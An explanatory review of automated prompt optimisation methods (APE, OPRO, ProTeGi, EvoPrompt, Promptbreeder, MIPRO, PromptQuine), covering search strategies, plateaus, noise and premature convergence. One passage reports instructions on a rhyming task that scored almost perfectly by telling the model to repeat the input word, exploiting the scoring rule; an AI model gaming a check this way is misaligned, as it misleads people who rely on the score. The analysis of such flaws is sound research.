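# Automated prompt optimisation for large language models: how the search works, why it stalls and how stable its gains are

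## Prompt optimisation as a search problem

Automated prompt optimisation uses software to find the wording of an instruction under which a large language model does a given task best. A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from the text before it. The prompt is the text that a user or developer supplies. In a typical method, an optimiser model writes candidate prompts, and a program runs the target model, whose prompt needs improving, with each candidate on examples with known answers. The program scores the results and returns the best candidates to the optimiser model for another round of rewriting. Scores often climb for a few rounds and then level off, and researchers disagree about why.

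### Why wording changes accuracy

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) defines a prompt as the input x to a model that generates its output y according to the conditional probability Pr(y | x). Because this probability depends on every token of x, a rewording that seems trivial to a human reader shifts the probabilities of all possible answers, sometimes enough to change the model's answer.

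The shifts can be large. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, cites Sclar and colleagues, who found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between prompts that differed only in formatting, such as separators, capitals and spacing. Sadrieh also cites Cao and colleagues, who found a gap of 45 points between the best and worst phrasing for Llama-2-70B-chat, an older open model. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports swings of 30 points from changing only the character between worked examples. The better prompt doesn't always look better to a person. Wang, Hu and Bing (2025), in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, pruned a popular reasoning prompt to "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer" and raised InstructGPT's accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems from 81.5 to 86.7 per cent.

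It is only partly clear why models behave like this. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, tracked internal vectors through the layers of small open models (up to four billion parameters). The vectors for two prompts with the same meaning started close together and drifted apart from layer to layer, whereas an image classifier tends to pull similar inputs together. When Liu and Chu forced the two vectors to coincide at a chosen layer, the sensitivity fell, which suggests that the drift helps cause it.

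Some of the reported sensitivity to phrasing comes from how answers are scored. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tried twelve prompt phrasings on a set of science questions with Gemma-2, a small Google model. Under a conventional mechanical scoring rule, its accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 per cent, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model judged whether the meaning of each answer was correct, the standard deviation was half a point. An optimiser raises whatever score it is given, so if the scoring rule requires a particular format, part of the gain may come from getting the target model to put its answer where the scoring program looks for it. That gain is useful mainly when the software that will use the answers has equally strict format requirements.

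Average scores also obscure large differences between prompts on individual examples. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o 198 graduate-level science questions 100 times each, opening either with "Please" or with "I order you". The choice changed accuracy on single questions by as much as 60 points, in either direction, but the differences cancelled out over the whole set. Sadrieh likewise attributes 54 per cent of the variability on individual examples to the interaction between phrasing and example. One prompt therefore usually does better than another on some examples and worse on others, so its score depends on which examples are in the sample.

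According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), newer models depend less on carefully chosen worked examples but are still sensitive to phrasing, the requested output format and the available tools.

People automate the choice of prompt mostly because choosing by hand is slow and has to be redone for each new model. *GRAPE* (2026) says it also has to be redone for each new task. Xiao and Zhu add that human experts tend to try the kinds of prompt that come to mind and so miss others that would work.

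### The objective and its estimate

Write P for the set of all possible prompts, D for the distribution of examples that the task throws up (each a question x with a correct answer y), M(x; p) for the target model's answer to x under prompt p, and s for a scoring function between 0 and 1. The goal is then

p* = arg max over p ∈ P of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎~D [ s(M(x; p), y) ]

The best prompt is the one with the highest expected score over the whole task. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs, the expectation must also cover this variation. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) writes it as an average over the model's possible answers, nested inside the average over the task. *Simplicity Goes Far* (2026) adds a budget measured in rollouts, where one rollout is one run of the target system on one example. It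 also lets the system have several modules, each with its own prompt, so the search must choose all the prompts jointly.

Nobody can compute this expectation, because nobody has all the examples. What methods compute is a mean over a finite sample of n of them:

Ŝ(p) = (1/n) Σᵢ s(M(xᵢ; p), yᵢ)

*Adaptive Prompt Structure Factorization* (2026) describes maximising this quantity on a validation set as standard practice among optimisers that reach the model through an interface. Others, such as *C-MOP* (2026), draw new batches of examples in each round. Either way, the estimate takes many rollouts. Testing thirty candidates on 300 examples takes 9,000, and estimating each candidate's score more precisely leaves fewer rollouts for trying new ones.

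A prompt's score during the search can overstate how well it performs on new examples. In *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (2025), a search on reasoning tasks raised accuracy from 0.40 to 0.80 on the examples that guided it, but only from 0.20 to 0.50 on separate test examples. Careful researchers therefore set aside a test set and use it once, to evaluate the prompt they have already chosen.

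### Searching without a gradient

Engineers train neural networks by following a gradient, which shows the direction in which to adjust each parameter slightly to improve the result. Prompt search through a commercial interface has no gradient to follow, because the provider returns text but withholds the parameters and internal activations needed to calculate one. Even with full access, the search would be difficult because a prompt consists of whole words, with no point halfway between "list" and "explain", and accuracy moves in jumps as answers change from wrong to right.

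Researchers who have the model's weights can get round this. *Automatic Prompt Optimization via Heuristic Search* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes soft prompts, which replace words with vectors of continuous numbers that a gradient can adjust. But these vectors need not correspond to any text, and an ordinary text interface cannot accept them.

The remaining option is systematic trial and error, in which the program submits a prompt, receives a score and decides what to try next. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) call this "noisy black-box optimization with expensive evaluations". It is "black-box" because the model's workings are hidden, and "noisy" because each score comes from a finite sample.

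### Neighbours and local optima

The simplest strategy is local search, which starts from a seed prompt, makes a small change, keeps the change if the score rises, and repeats. The prompts one change away from the current prompt form its neighbourhood. *State-Space Search* represents the search space as a graph whose nodes are prompts and whose edges are edits such as shortening, reordering or adding an example.

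The basic search used by Wang and colleagues goes through a prompt from left to right, tries deleting each token in turn and keeps each deletion that helps. It repeats this until no deletion helps. Deleting one token from a 100-token prompt can produce at most 100 different prompts, although there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways of choosing which tokens to keep. The search therefore tests only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, and which ones it tests depends on the deletions it has already kept. When Wang and colleagues randomised the order of deletions, separate runs ended at different prompts with different accuracies.

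Such a search ends at a local optimum, a prompt that scores at least as high as all its neighbours. A global optimum scores at least as high as every possible prompt. These terms are common in evolutionary biology, and *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025) defines them the same way for genotypes and their fitness.

A toy example shows how a search gets stuck. Suppose that a prompt has just two features, each present or absent. It may ask the model to work in steps, and it may ask for the answer in a fixed format. The accuracies, in per cent, are these:

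| | No fixed format | Fixed format |
|---|---|---|
| **No steps** | 60 | 59 |
| **Steps** | 58 | 75 |

Such numbers could arise if the model, when asked only for steps, reasons well but puts its answer where the marking program misses it, and when asked only for a format, puts its answer in the right place without working through the problem. When asked for both, it would work through the problem and put the answer where the program finds it.

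Consider a search that starts at 60 and changes one feature at a time. Adding steps lowers the score to 58, and adding the format instead lowers it to 59. The search rejects both changes and stops at 60, even though the prompt with both features scores 75. A search that can add both features in one rewrite finds that prompt in a single step.

The trap depends on the two features interacting. Steps alone lower the score by two points and the format alone lowers it by one, so the pair would score 57 if the effects simply added up. The pair scores 75 in the table, an interaction of +18. If effects always added up, each feature would help or hurt by the same amount whatever else the prompt contained, so a search could settle the features one by one without getting trapped. At the opposite extreme, where every feature interacts at random with every other, the GraphFLA paper gives the number of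 local optima among n yes/no features as roughly 2ⁿ/(n + 1). For 20 features, that is about 50,000 local optima in a space of about a million prompts.

Real prompts do show interactions, though not with every model. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) tested 27 combinations of output format, persona and urgency on 164 programming problems. With GPT-4o-mini, combinations of all three scored on average 7.6 points below what adding their separate effects would predict. In the worst case, which combined JSON output, an expert persona and a moderately urgent tone, the predicted score was 85.4 per cent but the measured score was 73.2, slightly below the 73.8 of a prompt with none of the three. With the two GPT-4.1 models, the average difference from the predicted score was under two points. Each figure comes from a single run over the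 164 problems, so a point or two means little, but the gap between GPT-4o-mini and the GPT-4.1 models is much larger. These interactions are the reverse of those in the toy example, because parts that help separately do badly together, and they do not prove that a search would get stuck. They do show that it is unsafe to assume that effects add up with GPT-4o-mini, and they suggest that the same search could meet obstacles with one target model but not another.

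The toy example shows that whether a prompt is a local optimum depends on the changes a method can make. The prompt scoring 60 is a local optimum for a search that alters one feature but not for a search that alters two, even though the scores are the same. *Visualizing Multimodality in Combinatorial Search Landscapes* (2025) includes this dependence in its definition of a landscape, which consists of the set of solutions, the score and the neighbourhood. A claim that a prompt is a local optimum is therefore incomplete unless the available edits are specified.

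Larger steps require more rollouts. With 20 yes/no features there are 20 single changes, 190 pairs and over a million combinations in all. At 200 rollouts per candidate, trying every single change takes 4,000 rollouts and trying every pair takes another 38,000. Accepting a small loss now and then requires fewer. Wang and colleagues let their search keep a candidate that scores at least 96 per cent of the best so far. In the toy example that threshold is 57.6, so the search could accept the 58 or the 59 and reach 75 on the next change.

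### Four reasons for a flat line

Premature convergence occurs when the search concentrates on one narrow group of similar prompts before it has tried better regions. A search has reached a plateau when its best score has stopped rising. People often take a plateau as a sign of premature convergence, but a plateau has at least four possible causes.

One reason the search can stall is a local optimum, where no change the method can make improves the prompt. The remedy is to try a different or larger kind of change.

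A search can also stall because its candidates are too similar. An optimiser model that rewrites whole prompts could add steps and a format in one go, so the prompt at 60 is not strictly a local optimum for it. But if it writes fifty polite paraphrases of the seed prompt, none of which specifies a format, the score stays at 60. Allowing bigger changes doesn't help in this case, because the search needs a source of different ideas.

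Noisy scores can also cause a plateau. The search may generate the 75-point prompt, test it on a few examples where it happens to do badly, and discard it. Or an early candidate may, by luck, score so high that better prompts fail to beat it. Testing each candidate on more examples would help in both cases, but more exploration might not.

Finally, there may be no headroom, meaning that no prompt would make the target model do much better. Xiao and Zhu give the example of translation from Inuktitut by a model whose training data contained no Inuktitut. The model will translate badly whatever the prompt, and it needs more training data to improve. A model that already answers nearly everything correctly also has no headroom.

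All four causes look alike on a chart of best score against rounds, and more than one can operate at once, so a flat curve alone is weak evidence for any of them. This matters because the causes call for different remedies.

Researchers disagree about what a prompt search needs to succeed. Wang and colleagues hold that searches get stuck too early in poor local optima and need to explore more widely. Hu and colleagues, whose ZOPO method Sadrieh summarises, argue that well-performing local optima are common, so finding a good one nearby is enough. According to Zhu and colleagues, Melcer and colleagues attribute the gains to trying varied prompts and selecting among them on validation examples, which would make elaborate refinement largely unnecessary.

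## How the methods generate, score and refine prompts

All the methods discussed here repeatedly propose candidate prompts, score them and keep some for the next round. They differ mainly in the input given to the optimiser model and in how many candidates they keep. These choices determine which prompts a search can reach, and therefore where it can get stuck.

Current methods build on six published between 2022 and 2024. Researchers tested those six on models now long out of date, so the accuracies below are a poor guide to what prompt optimisation achieves today. Comparisons within one experiment are still useful because they show what happens when one part of the loop changes.

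### APE: draw many instructions and keep the best

Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), which needs no seed prompt, only examples of inputs with their correct outputs. The program puts a few examples into a template in which a friend received an instruction and wrote these outputs, and the optimiser model fills in the missing instruction. Given "cat → cats" and four similar pairs, it might write "Turn the word into its plural". The model's word choice is partly random, so repeated calls produce different instructions.

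APE samples 50 instructions by default. Zhou and colleagues tried sample sizes from 4 to 128 and found that the best instruction improved as the sample grew, but by less and less. With 64 samples, it matched instructions written by people.

The usual score is the share of examples that the target model answers correctly. Zhou and colleagues also tried the probability that the target model assigns to the correct answer, which gives a finer scale, but accuracy agreed better with performance on test examples. To save rollouts, the program can test all the candidates on a small subset of examples, drop the weak ones, and repeat with fresh examples until only a few candidates remain.

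On a rhyming task, four of the five instructions left after filtering told the target model to repeat the input word. They scored almost perfectly because the scoring rule counted every word as rhyming with itself.

Plain APE generates instructions once and selects the best, without refining them. Zhou and colleagues also tested an iterative version, which keeps the top few per cent of instructions, has the optimiser model write a variation of each "while keeping the semantic meaning", scores the variations and repeats. The average quality of the candidates rose at first and seemed to stabilise after three rounds, while the best instruction tended to stay the same. On six tasks, iteration helped slightly where plain APE had fallen short of human instructions and made little difference elsewhere, so Zhou and colleagues made the version without iteration their default.

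This is the best-known early report of a prompt search levelling off, but it concerns a very narrow kind of search. The template for generating new candidates requires them to keep the meaning of the old ones, so an idea missing from the first 50 instructions is unlikely to appear later. Some tasks also left little room for improvement. On forming plurals, for example, every instruction from the strongest optimiser model already did reasonably well. The result shows that paraphrasing good prompts adds little to a large initial sample, but not how much bolder rewriting would add.

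### OPRO: show the optimiser model the record

APE's optimiser model has no information about how its earlier instructions scored. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Optimization by PROmpting (OPRO), which includes those scores in its request to the optimiser model. The request lists the 20 best prompts so far with their scores, gives three examples of the task, and asks for a new prompt that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible. The program sends this request to the model eight times, scores the prompts it returns on a fixed set of training examples, and updates the list.

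OPRO does not restrict how a new prompt relates to earlier ones, so the optimiser model may reword the best prompt, combine two prompts or write something unrelated. A prompt's neighbours are therefore whatever texts the model is likely to write after reading the list of earlier prompts, and they change whenever the list does.

The list runs from the worst score to the best. Language models tend to imitate text near the end of their prompt, so this order encourages new candidates that resemble the best ones. Yang and colleagues found that it led to higher final accuracy than reverse or random order, and that showing the scores also helped.

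In one of their runs, on school mathematics problems, accuracy rose quickly and then slowed, a pattern that later researchers set out to explain. The run started from "Let's solve the problem", which gave 60.5 per cent accuracy on the training examples. By step 6 it had found "Let's do the math!", at 78.2 per cent. The next notable prompt, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", came at step 107 and scored 80.2 per cent. The first gain of about 18 points took at most 48 candidate prompts, and the next two points took about 800 more.

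A two-point gap on roughly 260 training problems is about five answers, which could easily be luck. The gap was wider on the 1,319 test problems, at 76.3 against 80.2 per cent, although Yang and colleagues singled out the later prompt for its high test score. The slow part of the search probably found a better prompt, but it took far more steps per point gained.

Yang and colleagues also explain why their curves rise in leaps. When a much better prompt enters the list, the optimiser model starts to write similar prompts, which replace the weaker ones over several steps. Once the list holds only good prompts, all eight new candidates improve. The same process can narrow the search, because 20 variants of one good prompt can fill the list.

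How fast this happens depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. At temperatures of 0 and 0.5, the optimiser model often repeated one instruction for tens of steps and the curve went flat. At 1.5 and 2.0, it often ignored the list, and scores didn't rise steadily. The default of 1.0 worked best. Yang and colleagues changed only the temperature, so it is unusually clear that the flat curves occurred because the candidates were too similar.

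How much the seed prompt mattered depended on the target model. With the pre-trained version of Google's PaLM 2-L, runs that started from "Let's think step by step" stayed ahead of runs from two weaker seeds throughout. With text-bison, a related model trained to follow instructions, three different seeds led to similar accuracies.

### ProTeGi: criticise the errors, then edit

OPRO's list contains scores but no explanation of what went wrong. *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer* (2023) contrasts this indirect guidance with methods in which the optimiser model first generates a written criticism of the prompt. The best-known is ProTeGi (Prompt Optimization with Textual Gradients), which Pryzant, Iter and colleagues presented in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (2023). The criticism is called a "gradient" by analogy, because it describes a direction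 in which the prompt is bad and the edit moves the other way. No calculus is involved. Whether such criticisms really guide the search is disputed.

One round works as follows.

1. The program runs the current prompt on 64 training examples and collects the errors.
2. The optimiser model reads the prompt with four of the errors and gives four reasons why the prompt might have caused them.
3. For each reason, the optimiser model rewrites the prompt to fix the fault.
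4. It then writes two paraphrases of each rewritten prompt.
5. The program picks eight of the resulting prompts at random.
6. A selection step tests the candidates from all the current prompts and keeps the best four.

One group of four errors leads to four rewritten prompts and eight paraphrases, 12 in all, of which the program tests eight. The four it keeps form the beam, the set of prompts that the search develops in parallel. In the published pseudocode, the search selects only from the new prompts, so a round can replace a good prompt with worse ones.

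The selection step has to find the best few of up to 32 candidates without spending hundreds of rollouts on each. Pryzant and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines: a gambler with several machines wants to find the one that pays best in as few pulls as possible. Here each candidate is a machine, and each pull is a test on a few random examples. One of their rules, known as UCB (upper confidence bound), always tests next the prompt p with the highest value of

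Q(p) + c √(log t / N(p))

Q(p) is the prompt's estimated score, N(p) is the number of examples it has already faced, t counts the rounds of testing, and c sets the weight of the second term. That term is large for prompts with few tests, so the rule favours prompts that either score well or remain uncertain. With 25 tests per prompt on average, it led to a final score of 0.83 on one task, against 0.77 when every candidate received the same number of tests. (The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of true cases found.)

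#### A worked example

In this invented example, which uses smaller numbers, a shop wants to sort customer messages into complaints and other messages. The seed prompt is "Is this message a complaint?", and the target model sorts 35 of 50 messages correctly with it. Each current prompt receives two criticisms, each criticism leads to one edit, and each edit gets one paraphrase. The beam holds two prompts.

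In round 1, the program runs the seed on a batch of 20 messages and finds six errors. One is "Lovely shop, but the kettle arrived cracked", which the target model did not classify as a complaint. The optimiser model generates two criticisms, that the prompt does not mention that complaints can be polite and that it does not define a complaint. These criticisms lead to prompts A and B, and to their paraphrases.

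In round 2, the program draws new batches for the two survivors. The errors are now different. For example, the target model marks "My parcel hasn't come yet. When will it arrive?" as a complaint, but the shop files it as a delivery question. The optimiser model generates a criticism that the prompt covers any problem at all, then narrows the wording. The two current prompts have eight successors in total, and the table lists the best three.

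| Round | Candidate | Origin | Correct out of 50 | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: "Does this message report a problem, even politely?" | Edit for politeness | 41 | Yes |
| 1 | A2: "Does the writer mention something wrong, even in a friendly tone?" | Paraphrase of A | 40 | Yes |
| 1 | B: "Is the customer unhappy with a product?" | Edit for the definition | 38 | No |
| 1 | B2: "Is the customer dissatisfied with an item?" | Paraphrase of B | 37 | No |
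| 2 | C: "Does this message report a fault in goods received, even politely?" | Edit of A | 45 | Yes |
| 2 | C2: "Does the writer describe a defect in a delivered item, however kindly?" | Paraphrase of C | 44 | Yes |
| 2 | D: "Does the writer say that an item is faulty, even in a friendly tone?" | Edit of A2 | 43 | No |

Accuracy rises from 70 to 90 per cent in two rounds, using 660 rollouts in addition to those used to test the seed. But the beam also narrows: after round 1 both surviving prompts come from the criticism about politeness, and after round 2 they are two versions of one sentence. Prompt B lost its place to A2 by two messages out of 50, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The search won't develop B further unless the optimiser model happens to write something similar again. A different first batch might have contained no polite complaints, and the search would then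 have explored different prompts.

#### Real edits and learning curves

Real criticisms can lead to edits that change what the prompt asks for. Pryzant and colleagues give an example from jailbreak detection, the task of spotting attempts to get past an AI system's safeguards. The target model had missed a request for information about child grooming that claimed to be for a school project. The criticism was that the prompt focused too narrowly on jailbreaks, and the edited prompt asked instead whether a message was related to child grooming. In an example about false statements, the seed prompt asked for "Yes" if a statement was a lie, but the edited prompt asked for "Yes" if it was true, which reverses every label. The loop depends on its selection step to discard such candidates.

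Pryzant and colleagues plotted the test score after each step on four tasks: detecting jailbreaks, hate speech, false statements and sarcasm. All four scores peaked at about the third step. The score rose quickly and mostly held on jailbreaks and false statements, but stayed near its starting level on hate speech and sarcasm, perhaps because the seed prompt already suited those tasks. They suggest that the scores peaked early because the search may have begun to overfit (fit quirks of the training examples that don't recur in the test examples) or may have got caught in a local optimum.

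We cannot tell from the curves which explanation is right. If a search is stuck at a local optimum and keeps its best prompt, its score should stay flat, so a falling test score fits overfitting better. But the score can also fall because the search has discarded a good parent prompt. Chance affects the scores too, because the test sets had 150 examples, and at that size an accuracy of 85 per cent has a standard error of about three points. Pryzant and colleagues averaged three runs, taking the highest test score in the beam for each, which slightly overstates the method's performance.

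*Introducing MAPO* (2024) describes a later extension that draws its feedback from correct answers and keeps a history of past feedback. It uses the same settings, with batches of 64, six rounds and a beam of four.

### EvoPrompt: breed a population

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *EvoPrompt* that methods like APE explore widely but waste effort, while methods like ProTeGi improve the current prompt but risk getting stuck in a local optimum. They therefore borrow from evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of solutions and breed new ones from it. EvoPrompt keeps ten prompts, some written by people and some generated by a model, and usually runs for ten rounds. The optimiser model writes the new prompts from existing ones, because cutting and splicing sentences mechanically would produce gibberish.

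The genetic version chooses two parents, with the chance of choosing prompt i equal to its share of the total score:

sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀)

The optimiser model combines the parents into one prompt (crossover) and then changes parts of the result (mutation). Once there are ten new prompts, the program pools them with the old ones and keeps the best ten of the 20. Most of the selection for better prompts happens at this step, not in the choice of parents. If ten prompts score between 0.45 and 0.50, the best has about a 10.5 per cent chance of being chosen as a parent and the worst about 9.5 per cent. When Guo and colleagues chose parents at random, the average score on two tasks was 47.5 instead of 48.2.

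The other version imitates differential evolution, a method designed for lists of numbers. It makes a new solution y from three existing ones by the rule

y = a + F(b − c)

Differential evolution multiplies the difference between two vectors, b and c, by a number F and adds the result to a third vector, a. For prompts, the optimiser model finds the parts where two randomly chosen prompts differ and changes only those parts. If one prompt begins "Classify the review" and the other "Decide whether the review", and the rest is the same, only the openings change. The model then works the changed parts into the best prompt so far and crosses the result with the prompt that may be replaced.

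Guo and colleagues reason that wording shared by surviving prompts probably helps and should be protected from changes. The wording might also have survived simply because the prompts come from the same earlier prompt. When Guo and colleagues let the model change any part of a prompt, accuracy on a task of spotting subjective sentences fell from 75.6 to 69.9 per cent, but the score on a text simplification task fell by only half a point.

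The two versions also select prompts differently. The genetic version keeps the best ten of all 20 prompts, so the descendants of one strong prompt can fill every place. Differential evolution compares each prompt only with its own offspring, so a mediocre but unusual prompt survives until its offspring scores higher. This should keep the population more varied. Guo and colleagues report that prompts from differential evolution varied more in length and gained more new words in later rounds, which they interpret as a better chance of escaping local optima. This evidence is indirect, since a longer prompt need not contain a new idea. Starting from the ten worst available prompts, differential evolution reached 48.6 on a sentiment task and the genetic version reached 47.8, a gap smaller than the spread between runs of the genetic version.

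A run with ten prompts, ten rounds and 200 scoring examples takes 20,100 calls to the models, nearly all of them for scoring. Guo and colleagues ran iterative APE with a population of the same size, and considered it finished once the average score had risen by less than 0.3 per cent in two successive rounds. That took nine rounds on one task and 15 on another, far more than the three that Zhou and colleagues had reported. The number of rounds APE needs therefore depends on how many prompts each round contains and on what counts as levelling off.

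### Promptbreeder: evolve the instructions for rewriting

*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) starts from APE's levelling-off, which it attributes to a loss of diversity. Its population has 50 members. Each typically contains two task prompts, which the target model follows in turn, and a mutation prompt, an instruction for rewriting such as "Make a variant of the prompt". The program pairs the members at random and scores them on 100 random training examples. It then overwrites the loser of each pair with an altered copy of the winner. A run typically lasts 20 to 30 generations.

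For each alteration, the program picks one of nine operators with equal probability. Some apply the mutation prompt to a task prompt, and others rewrite the mutation prompt itself, so the way the search alters prompts can change during a run. One operator has the model write a new hint from the problem description alone, which lets the search try prompts unlike the current ones at any time. Another shows the model a list of current prompts with near-duplicates removed.

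Fernando and colleagues left the scores out of that list because, in early trials, the model couldn't make use of them and copied existing entries. Yang and colleagues had found that showing scores helped models from the same PaLM 2 family. The two methods laid out their lists differently, so the benefit of showing scores may depend on such details. Fernando and colleagues also report that scores kept rising throughout a typical run, whereas those of iterative APE levelled off. The runs used different tasks and models, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the added diversity.

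### MIPRO: search over combinations

All these methods search mainly for better wording. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) also searches over demonstrations, which are worked examples placed in the prompt. It deals with programs that call a model several times, for instance once to write a search query and once to answer from the results. Each call has its own prompt, but only the final answer is scored, so it is hard to tell how much each prompt contributed to the score.

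MIPRO generates all its candidate instructions and demonstrations before it searches for the best combination of them. It first runs the program on training inputs and keeps the intermediate steps of successful runs as demonstrations. An optimiser model then reads a summary of the data, a description of the program and some of the demonstrations, and writes several instructions for each model call in the program.

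Even with only ten instructions and ten sets of demonstrations for each of two calls, there are 10,000 combinations, and testing them all on 500 examples would take five million runs of the program. MIPRO uses Bayesian optimisation instead. A statistical model estimates from past trials which choices tend to go with high scores, and MIPRO tries promising combinations on small random batches of examples. At regular intervals, it tests the combination with the highest average score so far on the full training set. It returns the combination that scored best in these full tests, which gives some protection against choosing a prompt that was lucky on a small batch.

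However, nothing learned during the search can improve the set of instructions, a shortcoming that Opsahl-Ong and colleagues acknowledge. If none of the instructions mentions a rule that the task requires, the score will level off below what a better instruction would reach, however well the program chooses among them.

Their experiments also show that a search can edit the wrong part of the prompt. With Llama-3-8B, a small open model, choosing good demonstrations (worked examples) raised accuracy more than rewriting instructions on most of seven tasks. The clearest exception was a question-answering task in which the required format depended on whether the answer was a person, a date or a place. An instruction can state such rules, which a few demonstrations can't cover. Where demonstrations matter more, a search that edits only instructions may stall even though changing the demonstrations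 would still help. Newer models depend less on demonstrations, so instructions may now matter relatively more.

The current version, MIPROv2, is part of DSPy, an open-source library for building and optimising such programs. It follows the same three steps of collecting demonstrations, proposing instructions and searching over combinations. DSPy also offers COPRO, a hill-climbing method that improves the instruction for one call at a time. According to Manning's *Optimizing prompt instructions*, a book chapter on the library, users now generally consider two newer optimisers the strongest, SIMBA and the reflection-based GEPA.

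### Neighbours, survivors and randomness

A round means something different in each method, so it is fairer to compare them by the number of candidates tested. ProTeGi tests eight prompts in its first round and 32 in each later one, so it peaked at the third step after about 72 candidates. OPRO's fast improvement took at most 48, and APE matched human instructions with a sample of 64. In all three cases, most of the gain came within the first hundred candidates, whether the method generated them all at once or over several rounds. The tasks and models differed, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

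The table compares the methods at their usual settings. In all of them, chance also enters through the optimiser model's choice of words.

| Method | What counts as a neighbour | What survives a round | Other sources of randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| APE, single draw | None: each prompt is a fresh guess from examples | One prompt, at the end | Examples shown to the optimiser model; scoring subset |
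| APE, iterative | A paraphrase of a high-scoring prompt | The top few per cent | Scoring subset |
| OPRO | Any text written after reading the list of best prompts | The 20 best so far | Examples shown with the list |
| ProTeGi | An edit that answers a criticism, or a paraphrase of that edit | 4 prompts | Batch of errors; which successors the program tests; scoring examples |
| EvoPrompt, genetic | A mixture of two parents, then altered | The best 10 of 20 | Choice of parents |
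| EvoPrompt, differential evolution | A cross between the current prompt and an altered version of the best one | 10 prompts, each the winner against its own successor | Which two prompts supply the differences |
| Promptbreeder | The product of any of nine operators, including fresh prompts | The 25 winners, plus 25 altered copies | Pairing; choice of operator; scoring batch |
| MIPRO and MIPROv2 | Another combination from a fixed stock | The whole stock, with updated estimates | Contents of the stock; combinations tried; scoring batch |

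## The case that searches settle too early

Researchers who favour wider exploration argue that prompt searches stall mainly because of premature convergence, where a search settles on one kind of prompt and uses its remaining rollouts to refine it. If they are right, better prompts usually still exist when a search plateaus, and the same number of rollouts spread more widely would have found some of them.

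The argument rests on four mechanisms. Greedy selection discards prompts that score poorly now but would lead to better ones. The optimiser model sees the parent prompt when it writes a new one, so the new text stays close to the old. It also tends to propose typical changes, whether or not the task needs them. And a flawed seed prompt can introduce assumptions that the search never revisits. These mechanisms can operate together, so the argument is hard to dismiss. Keeping 20 prompts after each round instead of four slows the loss of variety, but that doesn't help if all 20 share a mistake from the seed.

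### How one prompt takes over a population

In the toy example with steps and a fixed format, the search rejected two slightly worse prompts and so never reached the best one. A search that keeps a population of prompts can also lose such prompts, because copies of the current best prompt take their places.

Suppose a population holds ten different prompts. To fill each place in the next round, the program picks two prompts at random and copies the one with the higher score. If the best prompt makes up a share p of the population, a contest misses it only when both picks are other prompts, which happens with probability (1 − p)². Its expected share in the next round is therefore

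p′ = 1 − (1 − p)²

If the leading prompt starts with a 10 per cent share, its share rises to 19, 34, 57, 81 and 97 per cent over five rounds. The size of its lead doesn't affect the speed, so a prompt that beats the others by one example in 200 takes over as fast as one that beats them by 50, even if the one-example lead is due to luck.

This calculation assumes exact copies, but real searches alter their copies. If the altered copies keep their ancestor's advantage, a family of related prompts spreads instead of a single prompt. Promptbreeder's pairwise contests lead to the same formula. Without the operators that write fresh prompts, a leading family in its population of 50 would grow from 2 per cent to over 90 per cent in seven generations, well within a typical run.

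Fresh prompts slow the takeover only if they survive selection. A prompt with a useful new idea may score badly at first because its wording is rough, and the search may drop it before improving the wording. When Wang and colleagues discuss letting their own search insert new words as well as delete old ones, they warn that selection by score may discard helpful insertions too early.

### A genetic algorithm that stalls

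Wang and colleagues ran into premature convergence while building PromptQuine, a genetic algorithm that shortens prompts made of worked examples. It starts from 30 copies of one prompt. To produce an offspring, it draws a fifth of the population at random, copies the best prompt in that sample, and deletes one to four tokens from the copy. Each generation has 50 offspring, and a run tests up to 10,000 prompts. No language model rewrites the prompts, so an optimiser model's tendencies cannot explain the premature convergence.

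In the simplest version, parents and offspring compete for the same places in the population. Wang and colleagues found that most prompts in the population eventually became similar, and most further deletions failed to raise the score. This happened mainly with weaker target models, such as OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, or with sparser prompts. They then compared several remedies by having GPT-2 sort Yelp reviews into five grades from "terrible" to "great", averaging the results over three starting prompts.

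- **Lower selection pressure:** the program picks parents at random, so even the worst prompt can have offspring. A stricter variant also bars it from trying the same deletion twice.
- **Immigrants:** when the average score stops rising, the program temporarily enlarges the population, for instance to twice its size, which lets weaker prompts reproduce.
- **Random restarts:** after five generations without progress, it replaces the whole population with randomly altered offspring, whatever their scores.
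- **Fitness sharing:** it marks down prompts that have close neighbours in the population.
- **Regularised evolution:** only offspring compete for places in the next generation, and all the parents leave.

Fitness sharing divides a prompt's score f by a measure of how crowded its surroundings are:

f_eff(x) = f(x) / Σᵢ S(x, xᵢ), where S(x, xᵢ) = 1 − d(x, xᵢ)/δ

Here d is the number of tokens that one prompt has kept and the other has lost, and δ is the radius within which neighbours count. If a prompt scores 60 and has two neighbours at distance δ/2, the sum is 1 for the prompt itself plus ½ for each neighbour, so its effective score is 60/2 = 30. An isolated prompt that scores 40 still has an effective score of 40, so it ranks higher.

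Both published versions of PromptQuine use regularised evolution. Wang and colleagues compare PromptQuine with alternative search methods only in curves, which show most of the alternatives ending with lower scores. Random restarts did best among the alternatives. The others hardly shortened their prompts between the 4,000th and the 10,000th candidate, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of stagnation.

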